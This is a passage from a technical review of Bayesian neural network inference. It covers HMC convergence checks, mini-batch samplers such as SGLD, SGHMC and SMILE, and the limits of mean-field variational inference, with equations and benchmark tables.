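| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 14,050 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 7,025 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 1,405 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

Dividing the number of steps by the acceptance probability suggests that a step size of $5\times10^{-5}$ would have needed about a third as many steps per accepted proposal as $10^{-5}$. But these acceptance rates come from chains that never reject, which can drift away from the posterior, so the rates may not hold once the acceptance test is applied. The smallest step size gave the best likelihood, and its acceptance rate is within the 60 to 90 per cent that theory recommends for smooth posteriors.

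### Did the chains converge?

The chains looked much better in their predictions than in their weights, some of which had a very large $\hat{R}$. About 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the film reviews had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1.

Other checks were also encouraging. Performance on CIFAR-10 rose slowly with the length of the burn-in and levelled off at about 50 iterations. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from a single chain, which appeared to lie on three separate peaks. Since HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, they concluded that paths of high density connect the peaks outside the plane.

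Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues re-examined the released samples in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2023) and reached a less favourable conclusion. All three chains favoured the same class on 90 per cent of the ordinary test images, but on less than 60 per cent of images with some kinds of artificial corruption.

The chains disagreed far more than they would from sampling noise alone, even with only 240 samples each. Sharma and colleagues created artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement, and these agreed on more than 94 per cent of images in every data set they tried. The real chains' accuracies were up to 8 percentage points apart on some corruptions, and the second chain was less accurate than the other two on every corruption tested. They concluded that each chain had explored only part of the range of plausible predictions, and that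 additional chains would probably find more.

The results differ from those in the original paper partly because the two groups measured agreement differently. Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain with the average of the other two, which is an easier test than requiring all three to match. They found 94.0 per cent agreement on ordinary images and 86.0 per cent averaged over all corruptions. Agreement falls on corrupted images under either measure, so the evidence for convergence is strongest on images like those in the training set.

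### Accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images

On ordinary test data, HMC beat the deep ensemble and the other baselines in both accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. It was about as well calibrated as the other averaging methods. In a further experiment that varied the prior and the temperature, the prior had little effect on predictions, and $T=1$ worked well.

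The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the test images at five intensities. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a mini-batch sampler that skips the accept/reject test.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
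| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC's 6-point lead over a single network disappeared on corrupted images, where HMC scored 6 points below the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues had expected the opposite, because researchers often recommend Bayesian averaging for this kind of change in the data.

They suggest that HMC does poorly on noisy images because each sample is a typical draw from the posterior, which fits the training data less closely than the weights found by ordinary training. Averaging many samples more than compensates for this on ordinary images, but not on noisy ones. In a small experiment that supports this explanation, they trained networks with two hidden layers on clean handwritten digits and tested them on digits with heavy noise added. An ordinary network classified nearly 60 per cent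 correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for a single HMC sample. Lowering the temperature to 0.001, which concentrates the samples on weights that fit the training data closely, removed this difference.

Incomplete convergence complicates this result but probably does not account for it. Averaged over all corruptions, the three chains' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, much less than the 6-point gap to the ensemble. The full posterior could do well only if all three chains had missed the same better-performing region.

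### What "gold standard" can mean

Researchers often call HMC with full-data gradients a gold standard. The term fits the algorithm better than any finite set of samples, because HMC's distribution is correct only in the long run. The 2021 samples are a useful benchmark for predictions on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but disagreement among the chains limits their precision. The best mini-batch sampler already agrees with HMC on those images almost as often as one HMC chain agrees with the other two, so another method is unlikely to agree much more often. On heavily corrupted images, the chains disagree too much to establish what the exact posterior would predict.

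Later work with full-data gradients has concentrated on reducing the cost for smaller networks. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, used a sampler whose particle always moves at the same speed. With $u$ for its direction of motion, $d$ for the number of weights and $B$ for random noise of strength $\eta$, the motion follows

$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Big(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid D)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dB\Big).$$

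The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes the components of the gradient and the noise along the direction of motion, so they can change the particle's direction but not its speed. Exact simulation of this motion would leave the posterior unchanged.

The method, called MILE, omits the accept/reject test. Sommer and colleagues argue that the test forces a sampler to take smaller steps as the number of weights grows. Without it, the samples are slightly biased, but a modest reduction in step size makes the bias small compared with other errors. They start each chain from a trained network and run it for 60,000 steps, using the first 50,000 for warm-up and tuning. At two gradients per step, a whole chain takes 120,000 gradients, fewer than the 2021 run needed for two samples.

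In networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, MILE predicted at least as well on six regression data sets as the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses its own trajectory lengths, and was up to nine times faster. On the bike-rental data, sampling took 5.4 minutes with MILE and 48 minutes with the No-U-Turn Sampler. The largest network sampled had about 106,000 weights.

In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) call MILE the "full-batch gold standard" for their tests on networks with three hidden layers. MILE has a small known bias, though, so at a fixed step size it would not reach the exact posterior however long it ran. For larger networks, including an 18-layer residual network with 11.2 million weights, they consider full-data gradients too computationally demanding and use mini-batches.

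Slow exploration remains a problem even in small networks. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) tests samplers that follow continuous paths and change direction at random times. On a medium-sized network for predicting Boston house prices, four chains of the ZigZag sampler agreed closely, with $\hat{R}$ no higher than 1.04. But each run was equivalent to only about 70 to 170 independent draws, and the paper does not claim full convergence. Chains of a second sampler, Boomerang, stayed close to the trained networks they started from.

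## Sampling with mini-batches and many short chains

Mini-batches make sampling practical for networks with millions of weights. With 50,000 training images, computing a gradient from a random batch of 500 takes a hundredth of the computation needed for the full set. The mini-batch gradient is noisy, and samplers differ mainly in how they handle that noise. Recent methods also start each chain from a network already fitted by ordinary training, so the chain only has to explore the surrounding region.

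### Langevin steps on small batches

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned stochastic gradient descent into a sampler by adding random noise to every step. From $N$ training examples, SGLD draws a batch $B$ of $b$ examples and updates the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(w)+\frac{N}{b}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

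The factor $N/b$ scales up the batch's contribution so that the gradient is correct on average. Without the last term, which injects noise, the weights would settle near a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps them spread out, and for small steps their distribution matches the posterior.

At any fixed step size, the samples are biased for two reasons. The batch gradient brings noise of its own, and SGLD has no accept/reject test to correct the errors of taking finite steps. A single weight is enough to compare these biases. Suppose the negative log-posterior is quadratic with curvature $\lambda$, so that the true variance is $1/\lambda$, and the batch gradient has variance $V$. In the long run, the samples have variance

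$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1+\epsilon V/4}{1-\epsilon\lambda/4}.$$

The numerator contains the effect of gradient noise, and the denominator contains the effect of leaving out the test. If each of 50,000 examples adds 1 to the curvature and has a gradient variance of 1, and the batch size is 500, then $\lambda=50{,}000$ and $V=5$ million. At $\epsilon=8\times10^{-8}$, gradient noise inflates the variance by 10 per cent, while leaving out the test inflates it by only 0.1 per cent. An exact test would remove the smaller error but would require a pass through all the data at every step.

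Smaller steps reduce both biases but slow the chain. In this example, the correlation with the starting value takes about 500 steps, or five passes through the data, to fall to 37 per cent. In a direction that only the prior constrains, with curvature 1, the same fall would take 25 million steps, or 250,000 passes. Separate step sizes for the two directions would solve the problem here, but not on a curved ridge, where the steep direction keeps changing.

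Welling and Teh remove both biases in the limit by shrinking the steps so that $\sum_t\epsilon_t=\infty$ and $\sum_t\epsilon_t^2<\infty$. The injected noise has variance $\epsilon$ and the gradient noise contributes $\epsilon^2V/4$, so the gradient noise fades faster. But smaller steps also make the chain explore more slowly. They estimated that once the injected noise dominates, crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/b$ steps, or one full pass through the data, and concluded that the method is "not a silver bullet". They tested it on a mixture of Gaussians, logistic regression and a method for separating mixed signals, but not on a deep network.

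### Momentum and cyclical step sizes

SGLD moves by a random walk. Momentum can carry the weights further, as in HMC, but noise from the batches then accumulates in the momentum. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014) counters this with friction. With $v$ for the momentum and $\widehat{\nabla U}$ for the batch estimate of the gradient of the negative log-posterior $U$, the method, known as SGHMC, repeats

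$$w\leftarrow w+v,\qquad v\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,v-\alpha\,\widehat{\nabla U}(w)+\sqrt{2(\eta-\hat\gamma)\alpha}\;z.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\eta$ the friction and $\hat\gamma$ an estimate of the noise that the mini-batches already supply, so the sampler adds only the rest of the noise it needs. The paper compares the friction to that of asphalt in street hockey, which stops a random wind from blowing the puck far away. SGLD is the limiting case of high friction. A widely used variant also adapts the step size for each weight.

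Neither method easily leaves one peak for another, because the small steps that limit bias also limit exploration. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, let the step size rise and fall repeatedly. For $K$ steps divided into $M$ cycles, step $k$ has size

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\operatorname{mod}(k-1,\lceil K/M\rceil)}{\lceil K/M\rceil}\right)+1\right].$$

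Cyclical SGLD starts each cycle with large steps and no injected noise. This is ordinary optimisation, and it moves the weights to a new region. As the steps shrink, the algorithm adds noise and collects samples. On a test distribution with 25 Gaussian peaks, standard SGLD chains of 50,000 steps stayed trapped near where they started, while the cyclical version found peaks that those chains missed.

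One cyclical chain can therefore visit several regions in a single run. However, the number of samples from each region depends largely on the optimiser and the schedule rather than on the region's posterior probability. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the bias of order $1/(\alpha_0K)+\alpha_0$, whose second term does not shrink as the chain runs longer. Their proof also does not cover the optimisation stage.

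### Starting from trained networks

Parallel chains don't need to travel between peaks. The current recipe is to train several networks from different random starts, run a short chain from each, and average all the samples' predictions. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) describes parallel SGHMC as a small change to a deep ensemble. The only difference is the injected noise, which vanishes at temperature zero. On film reviews, with a network of 2.7 million weights, parallel chains predicted slightly better than one long chain. Lowering the temperature made their predictions worse, so the noise gave a benefit beyond that of ensembling.

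In theory, each chain would explore the whole posterior if it ran long enough with suitably shrinking steps, but short chains stay near their starting networks. Pooling their samples gives every starting network equal weight, even if the posterior assigns far more probability to the region around one than to the region around another.

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) made this restriction explicit in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. They also reduced the bias from gradient noise by changing the order of the batches. Their sampler divides the data at random into batches, takes one step with each, and then goes through the same batches in reverse. This symmetry cancels the leading error. When the log-posterior is smooth and has a single peak, the bias is of order $h^2\sqrt d$, where $h$ is the step size and $d$ is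 the number of weights. With independently drawn batches, the bias normally shrinks only in proportion to $h$.

A network's posterior doesn't meet those conditions, so Paulin and colleagues sample a different distribution. They average a network's weights over the last few epochs of training, a technique called stochastic weight averaging, and use the result $w^*$ as a centre. The sampler's target has negative log-density

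$$U(w)+\frac{1}{2\rho^2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2,\qquad \rho=50^{-1/2}\approx0.14,$$

and a weight that moves more than $6\rho$ from its central value bounces back. On a network for classifying pictures of clothing, chains started around the same centre mixed well, with $\hat R$ close to 1 for the average training loss. That is evidence of convergence to the local distribution, and only for one summary of it.

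In the paper's largest experiment, the prior had a standard deviation of 1, but a weight that the data did not constrain would have a standard deviation of only 0.14 under the local target. In the 2021 HMC run on a different network, most weights had a posterior spread close to the prior's. If that is also true of this network, the local target excludes most of the range that the full posterior allows.

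That experiment used a CIFAR-10 network with 12 convolutional layers and 73 million weights. Each of four runs had 30 epochs of training, including 8 of weight averaging, followed by 60 epochs of sampling. The results are for single runs, not ensembles:

| Method | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | −0.548 | 0.0150 |
| Weight averaging | 89.4% | −0.562 | 0.0138 |
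| Sampling near the averaged weights | 89.8% | −0.309 | 0.0054 |

Sampling barely changed the accuracy but greatly improved the predicted probabilities. The accuracy also matches that of the 2021 HMC run, with a tiny fraction of the compute. But the networks have different architectures, so the match is not evidence that the short chains reached the posterior.

Duffield and colleagues worked at a larger scale by sampling only part of a model. They fine-tuned the last attention layer of the language model Llama 3, which holds 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They then used ten sampled versions to predict the last word of 100 scientific statements, in English and in Samoan, a language absent from the fine-tuning data. Disagreement among the ten versions separated the two languages with an AUROC of 0.95, which is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan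 statement receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one. A single model fine-tuned in the usual way scored 0.80. But on the English statements, the sampled versions had a higher loss than that model, 4.4 against 4.20.

The baseline was one model rather than an ensemble of ten, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from sampling and how much from ensembling. A single long SGHMC chain gave no such improvement, which Duffield and colleagues attribute to the chain staying around one peak. Diversity among the chains probably mattered more than local exploration within each.

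### Constant-speed motion with noisy gradients

In a 2026 study of mini-batch noise, Sommer and colleagues adapted MILE, the constant-speed sampler that needs full-data gradients, to use mini-batches. Ordinary Langevin dynamics with momentum needs friction to remove the energy that noise adds. MILE's motion, called microcanonical dynamics, needs no friction because its speed is fixed. The new method, SMILE, therefore adds no noise of its own and relies on the randomness of the batches. Its direction of motion $u$ follows MILE's equation with $\eta=0$ and a batch estimate in place of the full gradient.

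If the gradient noise is Gaussian and has the same strength in every direction, the exact continuous motion still has the posterior as its long-run distribution. Mini-batch noise is rarely equally strong in every direction. Let $\eta_i$ be the noise strength for weight $i$. Sommer and colleagues show that the noise adds a drift proportional to the slope of $\sum_i\eta_i^2u_i^2$ as $u$ turns. When all the $\eta_i$ are equal, the sum is constant because $u$ has length 1, so the drift vanishes. Otherwise the drift moves the particle in a way unrelated to the posterior, which biases the samples.

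Their remedy is preconditioning, which rescales the weights to make the noise more even between them. For each weight, the algorithm keeps running estimates of the gradient's mean and standard deviation, in which the newest batch counts for 1 per cent. It then divides the gradient by the estimated noise level, ignoring correlations between weights. It also omits a correction that is needed in theory when the scaling depends on the weights' current values, because the correction would take too much computation.

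The effect of preconditioning is clearest on distributions with known answers. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths, Sommer and colleagues measured the squared error in the average of each squared coordinate, divided by the variance of that squared coordinate. With unequal noise, preconditioning reduced this error from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.184 for SGLD. When the noise was also correlated, the error fell from 0.502 to 0.055. With even noise, preconditioning raised the error from 0.003 to 0.006.

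The preconditioned version also came close to MILE on regression networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, when both made the same number of passes through the data. Its log-likelihood was 0.633 on airfoil noise and 0.221 on bike rentals, compared with 0.665 and 0.226 for MILE. On building energy use, however, it scored 2.018 and MILE 2.204, a difference well beyond the variation between data splits, which contradicts Sommer and colleagues' claim that the method closes the gap entirely.

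### A guardrail in place of the accept/reject test

Chains from these versions diverged on a larger network, a seven-layer residual network with 428,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10, both with and without preconditioning. Sommer and colleagues tried a range of step sizes and a schedule that gradually reduced the step size, but neither helped. SGHMC remained stable on the same network. The constant-speed motion is very sensitive to step size. Large steps send it into regions of extremely low probability, and small steps explore too slowly to be useful.

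Exact microcanonical motion conserves energy, so the change in energy over a step, $\Delta E$, measures the numerical error. The tuned sampler uses it as follows:

1. After each step, it updates a running mean and standard deviation of $|\Delta E|$ and fits a gamma distribution to them.
2. If $|\Delta E|$ is above the distribution's 98th percentile, it returns to the previous weights and sets the momentum to zero.
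3. If the error is unusually large, it shortens the step by 2 per cent, and if the error is unusually small, it lengthens the step by 2 per cent. The thresholds make shortening about twice as likely as lengthening.

The second rule, the guardrail, resembles an accept/reject test but doesn't make the long-run distribution exact, because its threshold depends on recent errors rather than a ratio of posterior densities. By design, it cancels about one step in fifty even when the motion is stable. On an 18-layer residual network, removing it reduced accuracy from about 91 per cent to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

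Other evidence also suggests that leaving out the exact test is reasonable. Paulin and colleagues compared their sampler with a mini-batch version of HMC that includes the test, using logistic regression on pictures of clothing. The two were about equally well calibrated, but HMC worked best with steps of $10^{-5}$, 200 times smaller than the largest stable step without the test. The posterior for logistic regression has a single peak, though, so the comparison gives little evidence about a deep network's posterior as a whole.

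### Results on three larger networks

Sommer and colleagues ran eight chains on CIFAR-10 for the 18-layer residual network, which has 11.2 million weights. Each chain took 5,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and they kept every hundredth sample. With batches of 512, one chain makes about 154 passes through the data, far fewer than the 2021 HMC run needed for a single sample. The table compares averages over eight chains or eight trained networks. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

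| Method | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | −0.303 | 0.155 |
| SGHMC | 91.04% | −0.291 | 0.139 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40% | −0.258 | 0.126 |
| SMILE with preconditioning | 91.35% | −0.260 | 0.126 |

Cyclical SGLD, the older method, did slightly better than preconditioned SMILE on four of the seven reported measures and matched it on two, though it received extra steps for its optimisation stages. The differences in accuracy and log-likelihood are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment is stronger evidence for mini-batch sampling in general than for the new sampler.

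Most of the improvement over one network came from ensembling. A single trained network reached 85.4 per cent, averaging eight of them added 4.5 points, and sampling around each one added another 1.4. The gain in log-likelihood split in about the same proportion, with 0.137 from ensembling and 0.043 from sampling.

On a vision transformer with 22 million weights that sorts photographs into ten classes, preconditioned SMILE, at its best step size, scored higher than the other methods. Its accuracy was 77.3 per cent and its log-likelihood −0.771, compared with 76.9 per cent and −0.986 for a deep ensemble of four. Cyclical SGLD had a similar log-likelihood, −0.782, but was less accurate than the ensemble. Preconditioned SMILE was still sensitive to the step size. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy to 70.2 per cent and log-likelihood to −1.059, both below the ensemble's.

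The third network was nanoGPT, a small language model with 10.8 million weights, trained to predict the next character in a modernised text of Shakespeare. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, is the effective number of equally likely choices for the next character. Deep ensembles of four scored about 4.45. The older sampler, SGHMC, again did better than preconditioned SMILE, reaching 4.26 at its best step size against 4.30. But preconditioned SMILE tolerated a poorly chosen step size better on this network. At a step size ten times larger, its perplexity rose only to 4.45, while SGHMC's rose to 10.9.

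### Has sampling become as cheap as training?

In their 2026 position paper, Sommer and Rügamer argue that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that produced that starting point, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. They want researchers to focus on exploring the posterior with parallel chains and making the samples easier to use, and to spend less effort refining restrictive approximations.

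The compute measurements broadly support them. Sampling took about 10 per cent longer than training for the 18-layer network and about 2.6 times as long for nanoGPT. Paulin and colleagues used twice as many epochs for sampling as for training. Sampling is in addition to training, so the whole procedure takes two to four times as long as a deep ensemble with the same number of members.

A fair comparison would let the deep ensemble use the extra time to train more members. Sommer and Rügamer did this for airfoil noise, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. The ensemble needed 35 networks to match the log-likelihood of one chain, and training them took longer than running the chain. The 18-layer results, where the ensemble had eight members, don't include such a comparison. The position paper's summary of large-scale evidence also compares the 73-million-weight network and Llama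 3 with single models, although the paper elsewhere calls deep ensembles a strong baseline.

A more basic objection is that nobody can verify that the chains have converged. Sommer and Rügamer agree, and call sampling an approximate method whose flexibility makes it better than its rivals. Convergence checks on individual weights are uninformative because so many weight settings are equivalent, and checks on predictions can give better results when the chains are too alike. Sommer and colleagues also note that a high test log-likelihood does not imply a faithful approximation to the posterior. None of the large experiments compared its samples with a long HMC run on the same network.

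The position paper also accepts that chains in high dimensions stay in a local region. It therefore argues against worrying about small errors in each step, since having too few samples and poor starting points usually matters more. This is a sensible way to divide limited computation. But the accuracy of the result then depends heavily on which networks the optimiser found, and a sampler that stays local cannot make up for poor ones.

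Prediction is the largest remaining computational burden. Each sample is a complete set of weights, and every new input has to pass through the network once per sample. The 18-layer experiment produced 800 samples, so a prediction takes 800 passes, compared with eight for the deep ensemble. Storing the samples takes about 36 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from recent Bayesian networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from one ordinary network, even with the work divided among ten processor cores.

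They recommend saving most samples to disk, which takes few resources, and later distilling them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. Distillation methods are still largely at the research stage, and without them the time saved in training can be lost when making predictions. In the airfoil comparison, the single chain took less time to produce than the 35 trained networks, but each prediction from its 1,000 samples takes nearly 30 times as much computation.

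## Variational inference with independent weights

Sampling produces hundreds of complete networks that the user must store and run. Mean-field variational inference instead stores a simple distribution for each weight and draws networks from these distributions when needed. Training takes little longer than for an ordinary network, so researchers can apply the method to very large networks. But the method treats all the weights as independent, and researchers disagree about how much this harms a deep network.

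### The objective and one training step

For any distribution $q(w)$, substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence from the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\mathbb E_q\big[\log q(w)-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w)\big]+\log p(D)=\log p(D)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q).$$

A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence $\log p(D)$, which explains its name.

The mean-field Gaussian family gives weight $j$ its own mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. With a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, the ELBO's penalty term is

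$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(m_j^2+s_j^2-1-\log s_j^2\big).$$

Moving one mean from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the penalty. Shrinking one standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 adds 4.1.

The expected fit to the data has no such formula, so training estimates it from random draws. One step works as follows:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon_j$ for each weight and set $w_j=m_j+s_j\varepsilon_j$.
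2. Run the network with these weights on a mini-batch of $b$ of the $N$ examples, and compute the gradient $g$ of $-\frac Nb\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$.
3. Take a small step that lowers $m_j$ in proportion to $g_j+m_j$, and $s_j$ in proportion to $g_j\varepsilon_j+s_j-1/s_j$.

Writing the random weight as a function of $m_j$ and $s_j$, known as the reparameterisation trick, lets ordinary backpropagation compute the gradients with respect to both. The standard deviation converges to a value satisfying $s_j^2=1/(1+c_j)$, where $c_j$ is the average curvature of the loss along that weight's axis.

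The method stores two numbers per weight, or 1,502 for the 751-weight network described earlier. A Gaussian that also models correlations between weights would need 751 means and 282,376 variances and covariances.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit on what this family can represent with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point $r$ on that line closer to the origin than either. Then

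$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

A similar bound applies to lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. If data near $p$ and $q$ reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 at both points, the standard deviation at $r$ cannot exceed 0.14, however far $r$ is from any data. The bound holds for every distribution in the family, so a different prior or a better optimiser cannot remove this limit.

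The main step of the proof holds the first layer's weights fixed. The output is then a sum of hidden units times independent output weights $v_k$, plus a bias $b$, so its variance is $\sum_k\mathrm{Var}(v_k)\,\phi(a_k(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}(b)$, where $a_k(x)$ is the input to unit $k$. For a ReLU, each squared term is zero up to some point on the line and then rises as a quadratic. A sum of such curves cannot form a hump between two low points. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so make a hump possible. A separate argument bounds the variance that comes from the first layer.

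Foong and colleagues checked that the limit comes from the approximation. On a problem with two clusters of two-dimensional inputs, HMC and the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. With mean-field inference, the uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at them.

Two hidden layers are enough to remove the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that, with enough units, some mean-field distribution gives an output whose mean and variance are as close as desired to any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function $h(x)$. Their construction makes nearly all the weights almost deterministic. One unit in the last hidden layer computes the mean, and another computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$, which is multiplied by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

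### Correlations from independent matrices

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue more generally that depth can replace correlations between weights. Consider two layers with no activation function, with 2×2 weight matrices $A$ and $B$ whose eight entries are independent. The network applies the single matrix $M=BA$, whose top row is

$$m_{11}=b_{11}a_{11}+b_{12}a_{21},\qquad m_{12}=b_{11}a_{12}+b_{12}a_{22}.$$

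Both entries contain $b_{11}$ and $b_{12}$, so they vary together:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_{11},m_{12})=\mathrm{Var}(b_{11})\,\mathbb E[a_{11}]\,\mathbb E[a_{12}]+\mathrm{Var}(b_{12})\,\mathbb E[a_{21}]\,\mathbb E[a_{22}].$$

If every entry of $A$ and $B$ has mean 1 and variance 1, the covariance is 2 and each entry of $M$ has variance 6, so the correlation is one third. The diagonally opposite entries $m_{11}$ and $m_{22}$ share no factor and are uncorrelated. With three matrices, every pair of entries can be correlated. Farquhar and colleagues extend this result to networks whose activations are piecewise linear and never zero over a whole region, such as the leaky ReLU. They do not show that a product can reproduce every pattern of correlations.

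They also tested whether real posteriors become closer to independent as layers are added. They ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights, using narrower layers in deeper networks, for a task with two interlocking crescents of points. They then fitted two Gaussians to the samples around one peak, one with all correlations and one with none. The gap between the two fits was large for shallow networks and almost disappeared for deeper ones, although the HMC samples were less reliable at some depths. The test detects only linear correlation, and weights spread along a strongly curved ridge can have little of it and still depend heavily on one another.

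Their comparisons on larger networks used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited late in training. On CIFAR-100, residual networks of several depths had about the same log-likelihood with and without correlations between weights. Results were mixed on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For a 152-layer residual network, the version without correlations was more accurate (80.0 against 79.1 per cent) but had about twice the calibration error (0.057 against 0.028). Farquhar and colleagues caution that SWAG gives only some indication of the true posterior.

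### What optimisation finds

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match almost any posterior predictive distribution if it is wide enough. But maximising the ELBO may not find such a good approximation, because the constructions in these proofs need many nearly deterministic weights, which the ELBO penalises heavily. For example, giving 1,000 weights a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4,100 to the penalty. A distribution with worse predictions can therefore have a higher ELBO.

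Foong and colleagues tested this by fitting a mean-field distribution to a reference with high uncertainty between the clusters, then maximising the ELBO from there, and the extra uncertainty disappeared. In networks with 50 units per layer, mean-field standard deviations between the clusters were often about a tenth of those from the infinitely wide network, and adding layers did not help. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable case, in which a network with three layers of 100 units showed clear uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC.

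The missing uncertainty matters when a model's predictions are used to choose its training data. Foong and colleagues started with five cases from a ship-propulsion data set and added 50 more, each time choosing the case with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | Infinite-width Gaussian process, chosen cases | Mean-field, chosen cases | Mean-field, random cases |
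|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With four layers, mean-field inference no longer did worse when cases were chosen by variance rather than at random, partly because its results with random cases had worsened with depth. Choosing by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third of its error with random cases.

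The two groups also used different standards. Foong and colleagues compared predictions with those of the exact posterior on small regression problems and did not alter the temperature. Farquhar and colleagues used the ordinary posterior in the HMC test but relied on benchmark scores for large classifiers. One of the ImageNet methods they cite, VOGN, reweights the likelihood, which changes the temperature.

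### Wide networks and unused units

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that as the network's width $M$ grows, the predictions of the mean-field distribution that maximises the ordinary ELBO, at $T=1$, converge to those of the prior, while the exact posterior continues to fit the data. The theorem covers networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd activation, meaning that $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, as with tanh. Each layer divides its sums by $\sqrt M$ to keep the prior over functions stable.

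This happens because the divergence term limits how far the means can move in total. The divergence is zero when $q$ equals the prior, so the best $q$ can have a larger divergence only if it improves the expected fit by at least as much. That improvement has an upper bound that does not depend on the width. Since the divergence includes half the sum of the squared means, that sum is also bounded, however many weights there are.

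With an odd activation, a hidden unit whose incoming weights are centred on zero has an average output of zero. To shift the prediction, $q$ must therefore move the means on both sides of the hidden layer. For one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, this leads to

$$\big|\mathbb E_q f(x)\big|\le\frac{2}{\sqrt M}\Big(1+\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as the network widens. Once the data can no longer change the prediction, any divergence from the prior only adds a penalty, so the best $q$ returns to the prior.

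The bounds are too loose to apply at ordinary widths, but predictions revert to the prior at much smaller widths than the bounds guarantee. With two training targets of $-1$ and $+1$, networks wider than about 1,000 units had an average prediction within roughly 0.01 of the prior's. How depth changes this is unresolved. Under the general bound, deeper networks must be wider before they revert to the prior, but in linear networks at a fixed divergence, extra layers make the prediction shrink faster with width.

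ReLU networks can avoid reverting to the prior because their hidden units have a positive average output even under the prior. Giving each of the $M$ output weights a mean of $1/\sqrt M$ shifts the prediction by the same amount at any width and adds only 0.5 to the divergence. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set on which this shift prevents the reversion. On the other data sets they tried, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse.

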